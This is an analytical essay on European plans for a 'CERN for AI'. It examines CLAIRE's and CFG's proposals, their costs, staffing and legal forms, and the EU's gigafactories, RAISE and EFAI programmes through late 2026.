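The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made CLAIRE more impatient. Hoos and Irgens published *AI made in Europe* with five colleagues on 26 June 2023. They judged that European investment in AI since 2018 had "mostly failed", mainly because the EU had made many modest investments, wrongly believing that coordination would make them add up to large-scale results. They argued that generative AI needed a single large computing infrastructure that no government or company in Europe had.

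This criticism also applies to part of CLAIRE's own plan, because a network of laboratories with regional centres is another way of coordinating scattered work. In the same statement, CLAIRE asked the EU to extend its funding for existing research networks. CLAIRE would presumably answer that the network needs the Hub to be effective. Even so, its argument now depended mostly on the Hub, which had been one of three tiers in the 2018 plan.

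CLAIRE supported its case with the history of the human genome, but it reversed the order of events. It said that the company Celera Genomics showed in the 1990s that it could sequence the genome, and that governments then launched a huge public effort to keep the knowledge out of private hands. In fact, the public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and Celera was founded only in 1998. Public researchers could keep pace with Celera partly because they had been at work for eight years, whereas a European AI laboratory would start years behind the companies. Sequencing the genome was also a task that could be finished, and a published genome stays useful, while a published AI model is soon out of date.

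CLAIRE put a price on its idea in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*, written with euRobotics, the European association for robotics, and dated 7 November 2023. The two organisations wanted Europeans to have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI systems by the end of the decade. They considered a system trustworthy if it met the EU's seven criteria, which include human oversight, privacy and transparency. They were especially concerned with AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots in hospitals and factories.

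The two organisations estimated the cost at €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029, or about €16.7 billion a year. The annual amount was about 12 times CERN's budget, by their calculation, and roughly 17 times what CLAIRE had asked for in 2018. If Germany paid the same share as it does at CERN, it would pay about €3.4 billion a year. They wanted EU members and associated countries, including the United Kingdom, to pay, and hoped to include Canada, Japan and possibly the United States. They compared the total with the cost of the Apollo programme but gave no breakdown by chips, buildings and salaries, so a finance ministry would have found the estimate hard to check.

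The proposal kept the network and the Hub, and scientists would still come for a fixed time and then go home. But the Hub, which in 2018 was mainly a place for research and exchange, was now supposed to help produce working systems that could replace ChatGPT. That is the job of a frontier laboratory, and the proposal did not explain how temporary visitors would do it. It did call for expert staff on site to maintain, expand and use the facilities, and they might have become a permanent team.

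CLAIRE and euRobotics thought a moonshot should be "easily assessed as complete", but theirs would not have been, because they did not specify how good the European alternatives had to be. The French company Mistral already sells general-purpose models, so an optimist could say Europe has achieved part of the goal without a Hub, while someone who expects European models to match the best American ones would say the goal is still far away.

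The timetable was even less realistic than the budget. AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023) quotes euRobotics president Bernd Liepert warning that Europe had less and less time to act. Spending was due to begin in 2024, within weeks of publication. At the pace of CERN's founders, an AI laboratory proposed in November 2023 would have been legally established in spring 2028, with less than two years of the moonshot left.

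### The call for a treaty

CAIRNE's demands have since become more political. According to CESAER, Hoos and Irgens drew on the association's December 2025 report to set out principles for a "treaty-based, publicly governed" research centre. They do not think scattered investments in computing will be enough.

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens ask a coalition of EU member states and "like-minded countries" to found it. In 2023 CLAIRE called for strong leadership on AI within the Commission, but its leaders now list independence from the Commission among the six attributes of CERN they want to copy. A coalition could start without waiting for all 27 EU members, and countries like Switzerland and Norway could join as equals, but it would have to find its own money and negotiate the treaty. The think tank CFG prefers a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU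 law already provides for.

CAIRNE's leaders have also changed their position on industry funding. *CLAIRE in a Nutshell* assumed that companies would help to pay. Hoos and Irgens now count purely public funding among CERN's strengths. This fits better with their complaint that Europe has become a "technological vassal" of American companies, but it means governments would have to pay the full cost.

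In a more recent version of its vision, CAIRNE still calls for a central research hub "modeled after CERN" that would give scientists and engineers a first-rate place to work. This version omits the earlier promise that the hub would have no permanent scientific staff. If the omission is deliberate, it removes one of the main obstacles to building large models there, but universities would again have reason to fear losing their best people.

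### Why there is no Hub

By December 2026 the founders had built the association but not the laboratory. CLAIRE opened its headquarters in The Hague in 2019 and offices in seven other cities. Some of these offices depend on its members. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), for example, has hosted and supported the Swiss office from the start. CLAIRE has worked with the EU-funded research networks TAILOR and VISION, helped found the EU's industry partner for AI and robotics, and held a workshop with the European Space Agency on using AI to study satellite images of the Earth. Over 260 students and young researchers have joined a network of their own.

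These activities correspond to the network tier of the 2018 plan, but without the large research budget planned for it. The EU has funded several networks of excellence in AI that resemble the middle tier, but they are EU projects and do not answer to CLAIRE. No one has built the Hub, and its supporters and critics give different reasons for this.

Hoos and Irgens mainly blame the Commission. It had seemed to agree with them in February 2020, when it proposed the "lighthouse centre" in a white paper and warned that Europe "cannot afford to maintain the current fragmented landscape". Hoos told Times Higher Education that this was a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN. But the Commission then supported networks and computing sites in many countries, which Hoos and Irgens do not accept as a substitute.

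Critics doubt that Europe needs a new central site. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre and coordinates the group of countries behind the LUMI supercomputer, told Science|Business in April 2024 that a distributed institute would make more sense. He thought expanding existing facilities would be cheaper and produce better results than building new ones. Hoos replied that a moonshot needs "a visible focal point" and that the new centre's supercomputers should work only on AI.

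Koski's centre would benefit if money went to existing supercomputers, but his argument about cost is sound. Hoos's point about visibility is harder to assess. A famous site might well attract researchers who would never move for a share of a supercomputer in Finland, but to do that, it would need a good building and reputation more than its own computing hardware.

Money also divided the researchers. In its *FAQ*, CLAIRE joked that its relationship with ELLIS might be a "boy meets girl story". Anna-Lena Rüland of University College London later interviewed people involved in the debate and reports in *How to lobby for large international science projects* that ELLIS had no interest in supporting a rival proposal when the EU had so little money for AI. Members of ELLIS were among those who rejected the CERN label because computing power, unlike a collider, can be divided. Some critics also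 thought the label misleading because the political conditions that made CERN possible after the war no longer existed.

Rüland nevertheless considers CAIRNE's lobbying a success in one respect. Its founders wrote newspaper articles, organised events and persuaded several members of the European Parliament to support a CERN for AI during the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Eventually the president of the Commission adopted the comparison with CERN. This did more to popularise the comparison than to advance CAIRNE's plan, because a politician can promise something "similar to CERN" without accepting a treaty, a Hub or a budget of €100 billion. Once the Commission had its own version, CAIRNE had to explain why that version did not count.

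Rüland recommends that scientists in fields without big instruments present such projects as a mixture of central and local work. More countries would then expect to get something back for their money. CLAIRE's design combined the two from the beginning, with centres across Europe and a Hub. Its founders may have hidden this advantage by naming the plan after CERN, a laboratory known for a single enormous machine. With a better name, the Hub would still have needed funding, and none of the nine governments that sent letters of support has built it.

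## What shared AI development would need: computers, staff, money and legal form

CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for €100 billion without saying what it would buy. A 2024 report by Juijn and colleagues for the think tank CFG lists the chips, buildings and salaries that a shared laboratory would have to pay for. A second CFG report, published in January 2025, covers management, legal form and ownership. The laboratory would do basic research and build frontier models, with the aim of making AI that people can trust.

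### Chips and campuses

Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They based the number on what competitors were buying, not on what any particular research would require. OpenAI and xAI expected to have sites with 100,000 GB200s by 2025, and Google had ordered at least 400,000. EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had a total of about 32,000 AI chips, most from an older generation, compared with the 400,000 in the proposed laboratory's superchips.

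The plan puts the superchips on no more than five campuses with very fast links between them. With 40,000 superchips, each campus could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. The table gives the costs for the first three years.

| Item | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between racks |
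| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, chips in use 80% of the time |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |
| Total | €31.5 billion | |

The plan's summary presents €30–35 billion as a budget for computing infrastructure, but the total includes staff. Chips, connections and buildings come to €24.5 billion.

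The arithmetic contains two errors that cancel out. With a quarter more power for cooling and other overheads, the campuses would draw about 470 megawatts on average. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost €0.9 billion over three years, not €1.5 billion. The connections, at 43 percent of the chip price, should cost €5.6 billion, not €5 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would add less than 3 percent to the total.

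The chips matter far more, and they lose value quickly. According to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that rate continued and the laboratory bought chips equal to 1 percent of one quarter's sales, the same chips would equal about 0.06 percent of a quarter's sales three years later.

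Juijn and colleagues suggest that if the laboratory failed, it could rent its chips to companies and universities and recover most of the investment. That would work in the first year or two, while the chips were still in demand. Later the laboratory would be left mainly with buildings and power connections, which account for about a fifth of the total investment.

They also considered renting chips from foreign cloud companies but rejected this because Europe would become dependent on those companies. Buying from Nvidia would also create dependence, though a cutoff would take longer to have an effect. The American government could end a rental contract at once. It could not easily take back chips already installed in Finland, but it could stop Nvidia from selling the next generation. This worry is realistic, because in January 2025 the United States announced limits on chip exports that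 would have applied to 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland, before withdrawing them four months later. CFG proposes that the laboratory work on new hardware designs, but Europe would still need factories able to make them. For at least its first ten years, the laboratory would need American goodwill each time it replaced its chips.

### What a training run takes in 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave a rare indication of how much computing its models need. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that many took "considerably less" and that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post says the largest models may have used more.

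One CFG campus, with 80,000 AI chips, could complete such a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, and all five campuses together could complete it in three days. These estimates assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a bit under half of its maximum. The run would take about 28 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). If the laboratory spread the €24.5 billion for equipment and buildings over four years, each GPU-hour would cost about €2.20, and the whole run about €60 million. Even €1 billion, roughly what EFAI has to start with, would buy enough chips at CFG's prices to finish the run in ten weeks.

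Juijn and colleagues expected training runs to grow much faster. They thought the clusters companies were planning for 2028 to 2030 could train models with 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ operations, at least a thousand times Anthropic's figure. Training runs may still grow that large, but in 2026 a laboratory did not need 200,000 superchips to train a model near the frontier.

€60 million would not be enough. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends about as much in a year as CFG's laboratory would in three. Final training runs can account for only a small part of this. Companies also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. A public laboratory could avoid only the last of these.

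A newcomer would also lack Anthropic's methods. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic does not publish how it does this, so a new laboratory would have to rediscover the methods and would need more chips to get the same result until it did.

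CFG's number has held up better as an estimate of what it takes to compete with a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips at the end of 2025. CFG's 200,000 superchips would equal about 1 million H100s, close to the average for one of the three companies. Juijn and colleagues also had reasons for a large cluster that do not depend on the size of a single model. Researchers want to work where they can test ideas at scale, and a laboratory that pursues several methods at once needs chips for all of them. Those reasons are stronger after Anthropic's disclosure because they concern the search for better methods, but they do not show that the cluster has to have 200,000 superchips.

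### The hub and its staff

The 3,000 employees would mostly work in one city. Juijn and colleagues concede that a decentralised laboratory would be more open and more willing to experiment, but they think there are too few good AI researchers to spread around. They cite a study that found 55 percent of the top talent in the United States and Britain. Of the AI researchers who attend graduate school in Europe, 71 percent stay to work there and more than 13 percent leave for the United States.

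The computers could be in a different place from the staff. A hub for staff needs good transport, an existing community of AI researchers and a city where foreigners like to live. A computing campus needs land, fast connections and steady clean power, for instance from a dam or a nuclear plant. Each of five campuses would need about 94 megawatts for its equipment alone.

Every member state would want one of these sites, and Juijn and colleagues blame bargaining over such benefits for much of what has gone wrong with European AI. Their example is ALT-EDIC, a project in which 16 countries shared less than €100 million to train models in their own languages. They argue that all members would benefit from the research wherever it was done. The 2025 report also proposes running many projects at universities and companies across Europe, and CFG suggests that a country hosting a campus could pay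 for it.

This might settle where the campuses go, but there would still be only one hub. In 2017, when the EU had to choose a new city for its London-based medicines agency, 19 cities applied. The final vote, between Amsterdam and Milan, was tied, so ministers drew lots. The hub's city could not be chosen by lot, because the laboratory would have to persuade researchers to leave California.

Pay is another political problem. An average cost of €500,000 per employee is very high for a public body, yet leading companies offer their best researchers far more. CFG hopes that powerful computers and famous colleagues will make up some of the difference. Juijn and colleagues point to the British and American AI safety institutes, which found it easier to attract researchers after hiring the well-known Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. The head of infrastructure would probably have to come from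 a large technology company, because hardly anyone in the public sector has built a cluster of this size. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki call late infrastructure a "chronic problem" in the EU and want the Commission to be brave enough to hire from industry.

The EU has struggled to hire specialists. Its AI Office had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser. EuroHPC recruited only 21 people in 2023, for a total of 36, and blamed a shortage of specialists and of administrators to hire them. CFG wants the laboratory to set its own salaries and recruit people of any nationality. The law may allow that, but ministers would have to justify the salaries to nurses and professors in their own countries.

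Halving the cost of staff would save €2.25 billion, about 7 percent of the budget, but it would leave €24.5 billion worth of equipment with people who might not know how to use it. If most of the progress comes from better methods, the laboratory should cut spending on chips before it cuts spending on the people who invent those methods.

### Research on the ARPA model

CFG wants the laboratory to run its research like the American defence agency ARPA, now called DARPA, rather than like a university or a typical EU programme. ARPA employs few researchers. It hires a programme director to work on a difficult problem for a limited time, and the director funds the universities and companies that seem most likely to solve it. Britain and Germany have set up similar agencies, ARIA and SPRIN-D, but CFG acknowledges that it is too early to judge either by its results.

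Suppose an engineer in Turin wants to develop AI that can balance an electricity grid running entirely on renewable power, which is one of CFG's examples. She would answer a call for proposals, and if the laboratory liked her idea, it would make her a programme director on probation. For three months she would work with a panel of independent experts on her strategy, the chips and money she needed, and how to measure success. The panel would then advise the laboratory's leaders, who would decide whether to go ahead.

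With their approval, she could hire people and award grants without asking permission each time. She might pay a group in Aarhus to model wind farms and a Spanish grid operator to supply data, and move the money elsewhere if either disappointed her. The panel would review the work on dates agreed in advance. After five to seven years the programme would end, and the laboratory would publish the software, license it or help start a company.

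Work on large models and sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks does not suit a network of grants, so CFG's proposed laboratory would hire full-time teams to work together at its hub. CLAIRE's Hub would have had no such permanent teams. CFG's laboratory would spend at least a quarter of its staff and computing budget on basic research, so that programmes with quick results did not crowd it out.

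The ARPA model would let the laboratory start projects much faster than a council of governments could, but it is less clear how the laboratory would stop them. Five to seven years is a long time for an AI programme. A seven-year programme that began in December 2019 would be ending now, and its director would have planned it three years before ChatGPT. The reviews would therefore matter much more than the final date, but CFG does not specify what result should end a programme early. A director who had promised jobs in four countries would also have allies in opposing an early closure.

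CFG also expects most programmes to fail, and suggests that the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about 10 percent of them reached their goals. Juijn and colleagues envisaged three to ten programmes. If each had a 10 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, three programmes would give a 27 percent chance of at least one success, and ten would give 65 percent. The laboratory would need 29 programmes for a 95 percent chance, and each would get a much smaller share of the chips.

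ARPA also had a large customer in the American armed forces, which could buy the results of successful projects. A European laboratory would lack such a customer. CFG would employ "systems engineers" to look for users in industry and public services and to connect the programmes with each other. These engineers could find out what a hospital needs but could not make it buy the result. DARPA spent 7 to 9 percent of its research budget on such staff in 2017.

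### Treaty or joint undertaking

CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare legal forms, using six existing institutions as models. CFG wanted a form that would let the laboratory pay market salaries, take money from governments and companies, sell products and share the proceeds. It also wanted public control, full membership for friendly countries outside the EU and a quick start.

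| Form and example | Time to create | Independence | Funding | Non-EU states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation (CERN) | Years | High, with member states in control | Member states, some gifts | Can join as equals |
| European community with its own treaty (Euratom) | Years | Low, because EU institutions run it | Mainly the EU budget | Can associate but not join |
| EU funding body (European Research Council) | Tied to the EU's research programmes | Scientists choose projects, a Commission agency administers them | EU budget | Researchers can take part if their country is associated |
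| Joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | 10 months for EuroHPC | Medium, as a separate body under EU law | EU, states and companies | Can take part through EU programmes |
| European Research Infrastructure Consortium | Usually more than a year | Fairly high, with members in control | Mainly members, with limited commercial income | Can join, but EU and associated countries keep a majority of votes |
| National non-profit (the Belgian chip laboratory Imec) | Months | Depends on its statutes and funders | Grants and contracts with companies | Can take part if the statutes allow |

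CFG chose to make the laboratory a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create for research under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A joint undertaking can combine public and private money, pursue commercial uses and, if its board agrees, distribute profits. CFG rejected a treaty mainly because it would take too long. Under the European Research Council's form, the laboratory could not partner with companies or act as a legal entity.

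Speed is a good reason to choose a joint undertaking over a treaty, but the example of EuroHPC exaggerates the advantage. The Commission ran EuroHPC for almost two years after its creation, until September 2020. Treaties can also be faster than they look. CERN's founders signed an interim agreement in 1952 that let them start planning before the convention was ready. A joint undertaking would probably still be faster, perhaps by two years.

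A treaty would give the centre more independence than a joint undertaking. The European Commission proposes a joint undertaking, the EU's member states adopt it, and it follows EU budget rules. Hoos and Irgens of CAIRNE, who want a laboratory free of the Commission's control, could hardly accept that. A group of willing countries could sign a treaty without waiting for the Commission.

CFG's choice also fits badly with its wish to have Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. Non-EU countries can join EuroHPC, but they can take part only in activities under EU programmes they have joined. Britain might pay hundreds of millions of euros a year and still have no say over the rules of those programmes. A joint undertaking would be the sensible choice if most of the money came from the EU and the work had to begin soon. Non-EU countries paying a large share would have good reason to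 insist on a treaty. A national non-profit would be quicker to set up than either, and EFAI will be a non-profit.

Whatever the legal form, CFG would put politicians in charge of strategy. Each country would send one political representative to a board, and votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested. CFG does not give a formula. If the board divided half of the votes equally among 25 members and the other half according to CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would have about 12 percent of the votes and Estonia about 2 percent. At CERN, each has 4 percent. Germany's larger share would make it easier for it to pay billions.

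The board would appoint an executive director, who would choose the directors of research, infrastructure, security and operations. The board would have no say in daily business, but the directors would need its permission to add layers of management. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and one on the release of models. CFG prefers open political control because it thinks governments would otherwise exert influence behind the scenes. But a representative whose country is about to lose a programme might use both open control and influence behind the scenes.

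### Raising the money

The plan would cost €10.5 billion a year. Horizon Europe, the EU's entire research programme, has just over €95 billion for seven years, or less than €14 billion a year, so the existing research budget could not fund the laboratory. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues suggested that EU members borrow together, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they agreed on more than €700 billion, but warned that the laboratory would then have to pay for itself. At 3 percent interest, borrowing three years' funding, or €31.5 billion, would cost almost €1 billion a year before any repayment.

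The 2025 report proposes combining money from the EU budget, national governments and companies, with most of it committed at the start. Licence fees, company payments for particular programmes and rent from unused chips would come later, and CFG advises the laboratory to budget cautiously for this income.

CFG expects AI chips to last about four years, so after the first three years the laboratory would still have to spend about €4.5 billion a year on new chips and connections. Salaries, energy and maintenance would bring the total to between €6.5 billion and €7 billion a year, roughly five times CERN's budget, without adding any capacity. CFG wants members to commit for at least seven years, as CERN's founders did. With smaller commitments, the laboratory might be able to buy its first set of chips but be unable to replace them.

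### Who owns the models

The laboratory would own the models its teams built, and access to each would depend on how dangerous it was. Anyone could download the models that posed little risk. If a model could seriously help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, the laboratory would license it to vetted companies. These companies would receive the trained model, build products with it and pay by funding research programmes. The laboratory would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them, which would require a product team.

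Under this system, only the dangerous models would bring in money, because the harmless ones would be free to everyone. If the laboratory had to repay a loan, it would have a reason to develop the models that most need caution, or to call a model too risky to publish so that it could sell licences. CFG gives the final decision on releases to the board, but the board's members would represent the countries waiting for the income.

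The laboratory might not have to build every model from scratch. Juijn and colleagues argued in 2024 that if freely available models were as good as the best closed ones, the laboratory should mostly improve those and save its chips for new methods. Open models have nearly caught up in at least one field, cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones. That open model comes from the Chinese company Z.ai, however, and Juijn and colleagues want Europe to treat foreign AI in its power grids as warily as it treated Huawei's equipment in its phone networks.

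Reddel and Pataki propose that member states, as shareholders, receive dividends from profitable models, along with access to data and research. Juijn and colleagues want a system that helps small countries but still encourages large ones to invest more. These aims conflict. If dividends followed CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would receive about 120 times as much as Estonia, and shifting money towards Estonia would make investing less attractive to Germany. Free access to the models may help small countries more than dividends, because an Estonian hospital can use a model as much as a German one can.

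Companies could take part in several ways. A pharmaceutical company could pay for a programme on new medicines, contribute data and chemists, and receive part of the rights to the results. A chip maker might invest at the start in return for secure computing. Data centre operators could offer low prices to gain a large, reliable customer. All of them could advise the laboratory, but none would vote on its board.

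Juijn and colleagues warn that some companies may try to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed, and they expect the laboratory's leaders to prevent it. CAIRNE's leaders, who now want purely public funding, would see the same danger. Preventing this would be hardest with the companies the laboratory relied on most. If a data centre operator ran all five campuses, the executive director could not easily replace it, even if it had no vote.

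## What the EU and its member states have set up so far

By December 2026 the EU had three programmes that each covered part of what people mean by a CERN for AI. The AI gigafactories will supply computing power. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, brings together grants, data and tools for scientists who work with AI. EFAI, the European Future AI Initiative, will be a research laboratory. None follows CLAIRE's plan. Funding ranges from about €100 million for RAISE to €30 billion for the gigafactories.

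### Advice on AI in science

In April 2024, before the Commission's president had made any comparison to CERN, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published an opinion on how European researchers could make more use of AI. According to SwissCore's *Idea for new EU institute on research with AI*, the advisors proposed creating a European Distributed Institute for Research with AI and a European AI in Science Council.

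The institute would give scientists extensive computing power, a cloud infrastructure and training, according to SCNAT's summary of the advice, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*. The council would fund researchers in any discipline to explore and adopt AI, as described in *We Need a New European Institute for AI in Science*, a notice from ALLEA, the federation of European academies. The advisers also asked for well-curated data with fair access, and for research on the philosophical, legal and ethical problems that AI raises in science.

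The advisers were considering research that uses AI, in chemistry or history for example, whereas CAIRNE and CFG mainly want research that improves AI itself. A chemist who uses AI to predict how molecules react needs chips, but she also needs her own laboratory, so it makes sense to give her access to the chips over a network. A distributed institute therefore suited the advisers' purpose well, but it is much less suitable for a team training one large model.

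Von der Leyen's pledge of July 2024 blurred this difference. A "European AI research council" sounds like the advisers' funding body, or like the European Research Council, which awards grants and has no laboratory, but her comparison with CERN suggested a laboratory. The following February, the European Commission (2025) again promised a council to pool resources, but RAISE, the programme that followed, is closer to what the chief scientists had advised.

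### The gigafactories

Commission President von der Leyen's announcement of InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025 was mostly about computers. The initiative was supposed to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI* quotes her calling it a "unique public-private partnership, akin to a CERN for AI". She said it would allow all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", to develop very large models. Within seven months, she had compared both a research council and a set of data centres to CERN.

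The gigafactories build on an earlier scheme, the AI factories. Under that scheme, the EU and its members upgrade public supercomputers or build new ones suited to AI, and give researchers and companies time on them. Science|Business reported that by February 2025 they had committed €10 billion to these factories and announced seven, with five more to follow shortly. A gigafactory would have about 100,000 of the latest chips, around four times as many as an AI factory. The first plan, reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, was for four gigafactories specialising in the largest and most complex models.

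Most of the €200 billion was to be private money. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, had pledged €150 billion of it. Communications of the ACM asked EU officials and the group how far they had got in finding contributors. Both declined to be interviewed, and the group's spokeswoman said only that investors "stand ready" with the money. Outsiders therefore could not check the pledges, and some of the money might have gone into European AI anyway.

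By the time the Commission invited bids on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven gigafactories, each with at least 100,000 chips. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission was offering €10 billion and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The EU had 19 AI data centres at the time. If each gigafactory is four times as powerful as one of these, seven would add the equivalent of 28, giving the EU about two and a half times as much capacity.

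Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the public money actually committed at only about €1 billion. The €10 billion figure could also be right if most of that money depends on budgets that the EU and national governments have yet to adopt. Split among seven sites, €10 billion would give each about €1.4 billion, while €1 billion would give each about €140 million. CFG's 2024 plan puts the cost of chips, connections and buildings at about €61,000 per chip. At that price, €140 million would equip a site with about 2,300 chips.

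Even the full €30 billion may not be enough. It works out to €4.3 billion per gigafactory, compared with €5 billion under the 2025 plan. At CFG's prices, €4.3 billion would buy about 70,000 chips rather than 100,000. A bidder might negotiate a lower price or borrow against future income from customers. But newer chips cost more than the ones CFG priced, and their makers have little reason to offer discounts while demand is high.

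Companies will build the gigafactories and provide two-thirds of the money, so they will want paying customers. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's parent group, are among the firms competing for the contracts, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. Seven gigafactories running without interruption would provide about 6.1 billion GPU-hours a year. If computing time were divided in proportion to funding, researchers and public bodies would get a third of that, or around 2 billion. That would be a very large amount for European science, but the gigafactories would still mainly serve other customers, whereas CERN runs its collider for physicists.

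The gigafactories could reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. A report that the Commission sent to the European Parliament in June 2026 noted that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American. It warned that foreign authorities might gain access to European data, or that a service might be interrupted. A European-owned data centre in Europe lowers both risks, but its chips will still be American, as Stan points out.

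According to the same Commission report, electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. This price gap has a smaller effect on the total cost of training models, because most of that cost is for chips.

The gigafactories are a serious response to the shortage of computing power. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe". But the gigafactories resemble CERN's computer centre more than CERN as a whole, because they have no scientific programme of their own and nobody will work there on a question that the members have chosen together.

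### RAISE

On 8 October 2025 the European Commission published its plan for RAISE in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science*. On 3 November, Virkkunen and the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, launched a pilot at a summit in Copenhagen. The European Office of Cyprus's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* describes RAISE as a "virtual institute" that will help scientists improve cancer treatment, tackle environmental problems and predict the impact of earthquakes. RAISE has no campus, and the researchers stay at their own institutions.

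*Towards a European Strategy for AI in science* (Gomez, 2025), a presentation by a Commission official, lists four things that RAISE should combine: research funding, compute, data and excellent people. Suppose a seismologist in Athens wants to predict which buildings an earthquake would damage most. She has Greek records but also needs Italian and Romanian ones, computing power to train a model, a colleague who knows machine learning, and money for that colleague's salary. At present, she might win a grant in spring but be refused supercomputer time in autumn. If RAISE works as planned, a single programme would help her with all four needs.

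RAISE has €107 million from Horizon Europe, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. CERN spends slightly more than that in a month. In 2018, the ELLIS researchers asked for about €100 million for infrastructure at each of their sites.

In November 2026 a consortium called the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI) won the Commission's competition to pilot the virtual institute. According to *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026), a report from the Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce, ELAI's partners come from 17 countries and will work on the most important problems in AI research. This gives RAISE a group concerned with AI itself, which the chief scientists' institute lacked. Even if ELAI received the whole €107 million, it would have only about €6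 million per country. That could pay for a few dozen researchers in each for a year or two, but not for training large models.

The Commission controls most of this. It wrote the strategy, ran the competition and provides the money through its research programme. It also wants a partnership with member states and industry, and has invited applications for an academic advisory board, as Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* reports. The board can advise the Commission but cannot overrule it, whereas CERN's Council can overrule its Director-General.

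In October 2026 the Commission asked companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE in kind, with access to models, chips, software, data or training. The first to pledge contributions included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, the publisher Elsevier and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The Commission announced this on 15 October, the same day CERN announced its own agreement with Mistral.

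Donors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. This condition is hard to enforce because such donations also benefit the donor's business. Biologists who learn to work with Google DeepMind's models may keep using them when the free access ends, and laboratories that write their software for Nvidia's chips become slightly less likely to switch to a competitor's.

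Before RAISE began, the Commission asked for views on why European scientists were slow to adopt AI and how this affected the quality and speed of their work. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, argued in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that slow adoption was a symptom of a deeper problem, Europe's lack of trustworthy AI of its own. It recommended a CERN for AI to address this.

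CFG is right that RAISE will not end Europe's dependence, and the list of donors supports its point. But a seismologist with a good foreign model can do better research now and would gain little from waiting for a European one. RAISE is a sensible programme for a goal that CFG considers too modest. The two aims compete only for money, and RAISE's €107 million would pay for about 1 percent of one year's costs at CFG's laboratory.

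### From the Frontier AI Initiative to EFAI

France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch a European Frontier AI Initiative, a laboratory that would build models, in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI initiative in the world. The think tank welcomed the design but thought success would depend on a clear mission, good arrangements for sharing resources, appropriate security, leaders who understood both technology and politics, and flexible governance.

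On 2 December 2026, France, Germany and the Commission launched EFAI together with Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI is very probably the same project under another name and with more members, because it has the same three original backers, the same non-profit form and much the same purpose. However, the governments could also have dropped one plan and drawn up another. If it is the same project, it missed its first-quarter launch date by at least eight months.

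The change of name from "Frontier" to "Future" may reflect a different ambition. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the English version of the communiqué from the French president's office, has a heading that refers to research "Beyond Large Language Models". EFAI is supposed to take on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding in computing power and engineering for a university. Its founders want it to practise open science, keep talented researchers in Europe and produce new companies. Telecompaper, by contrast, described it as a laboratory for frontier models.

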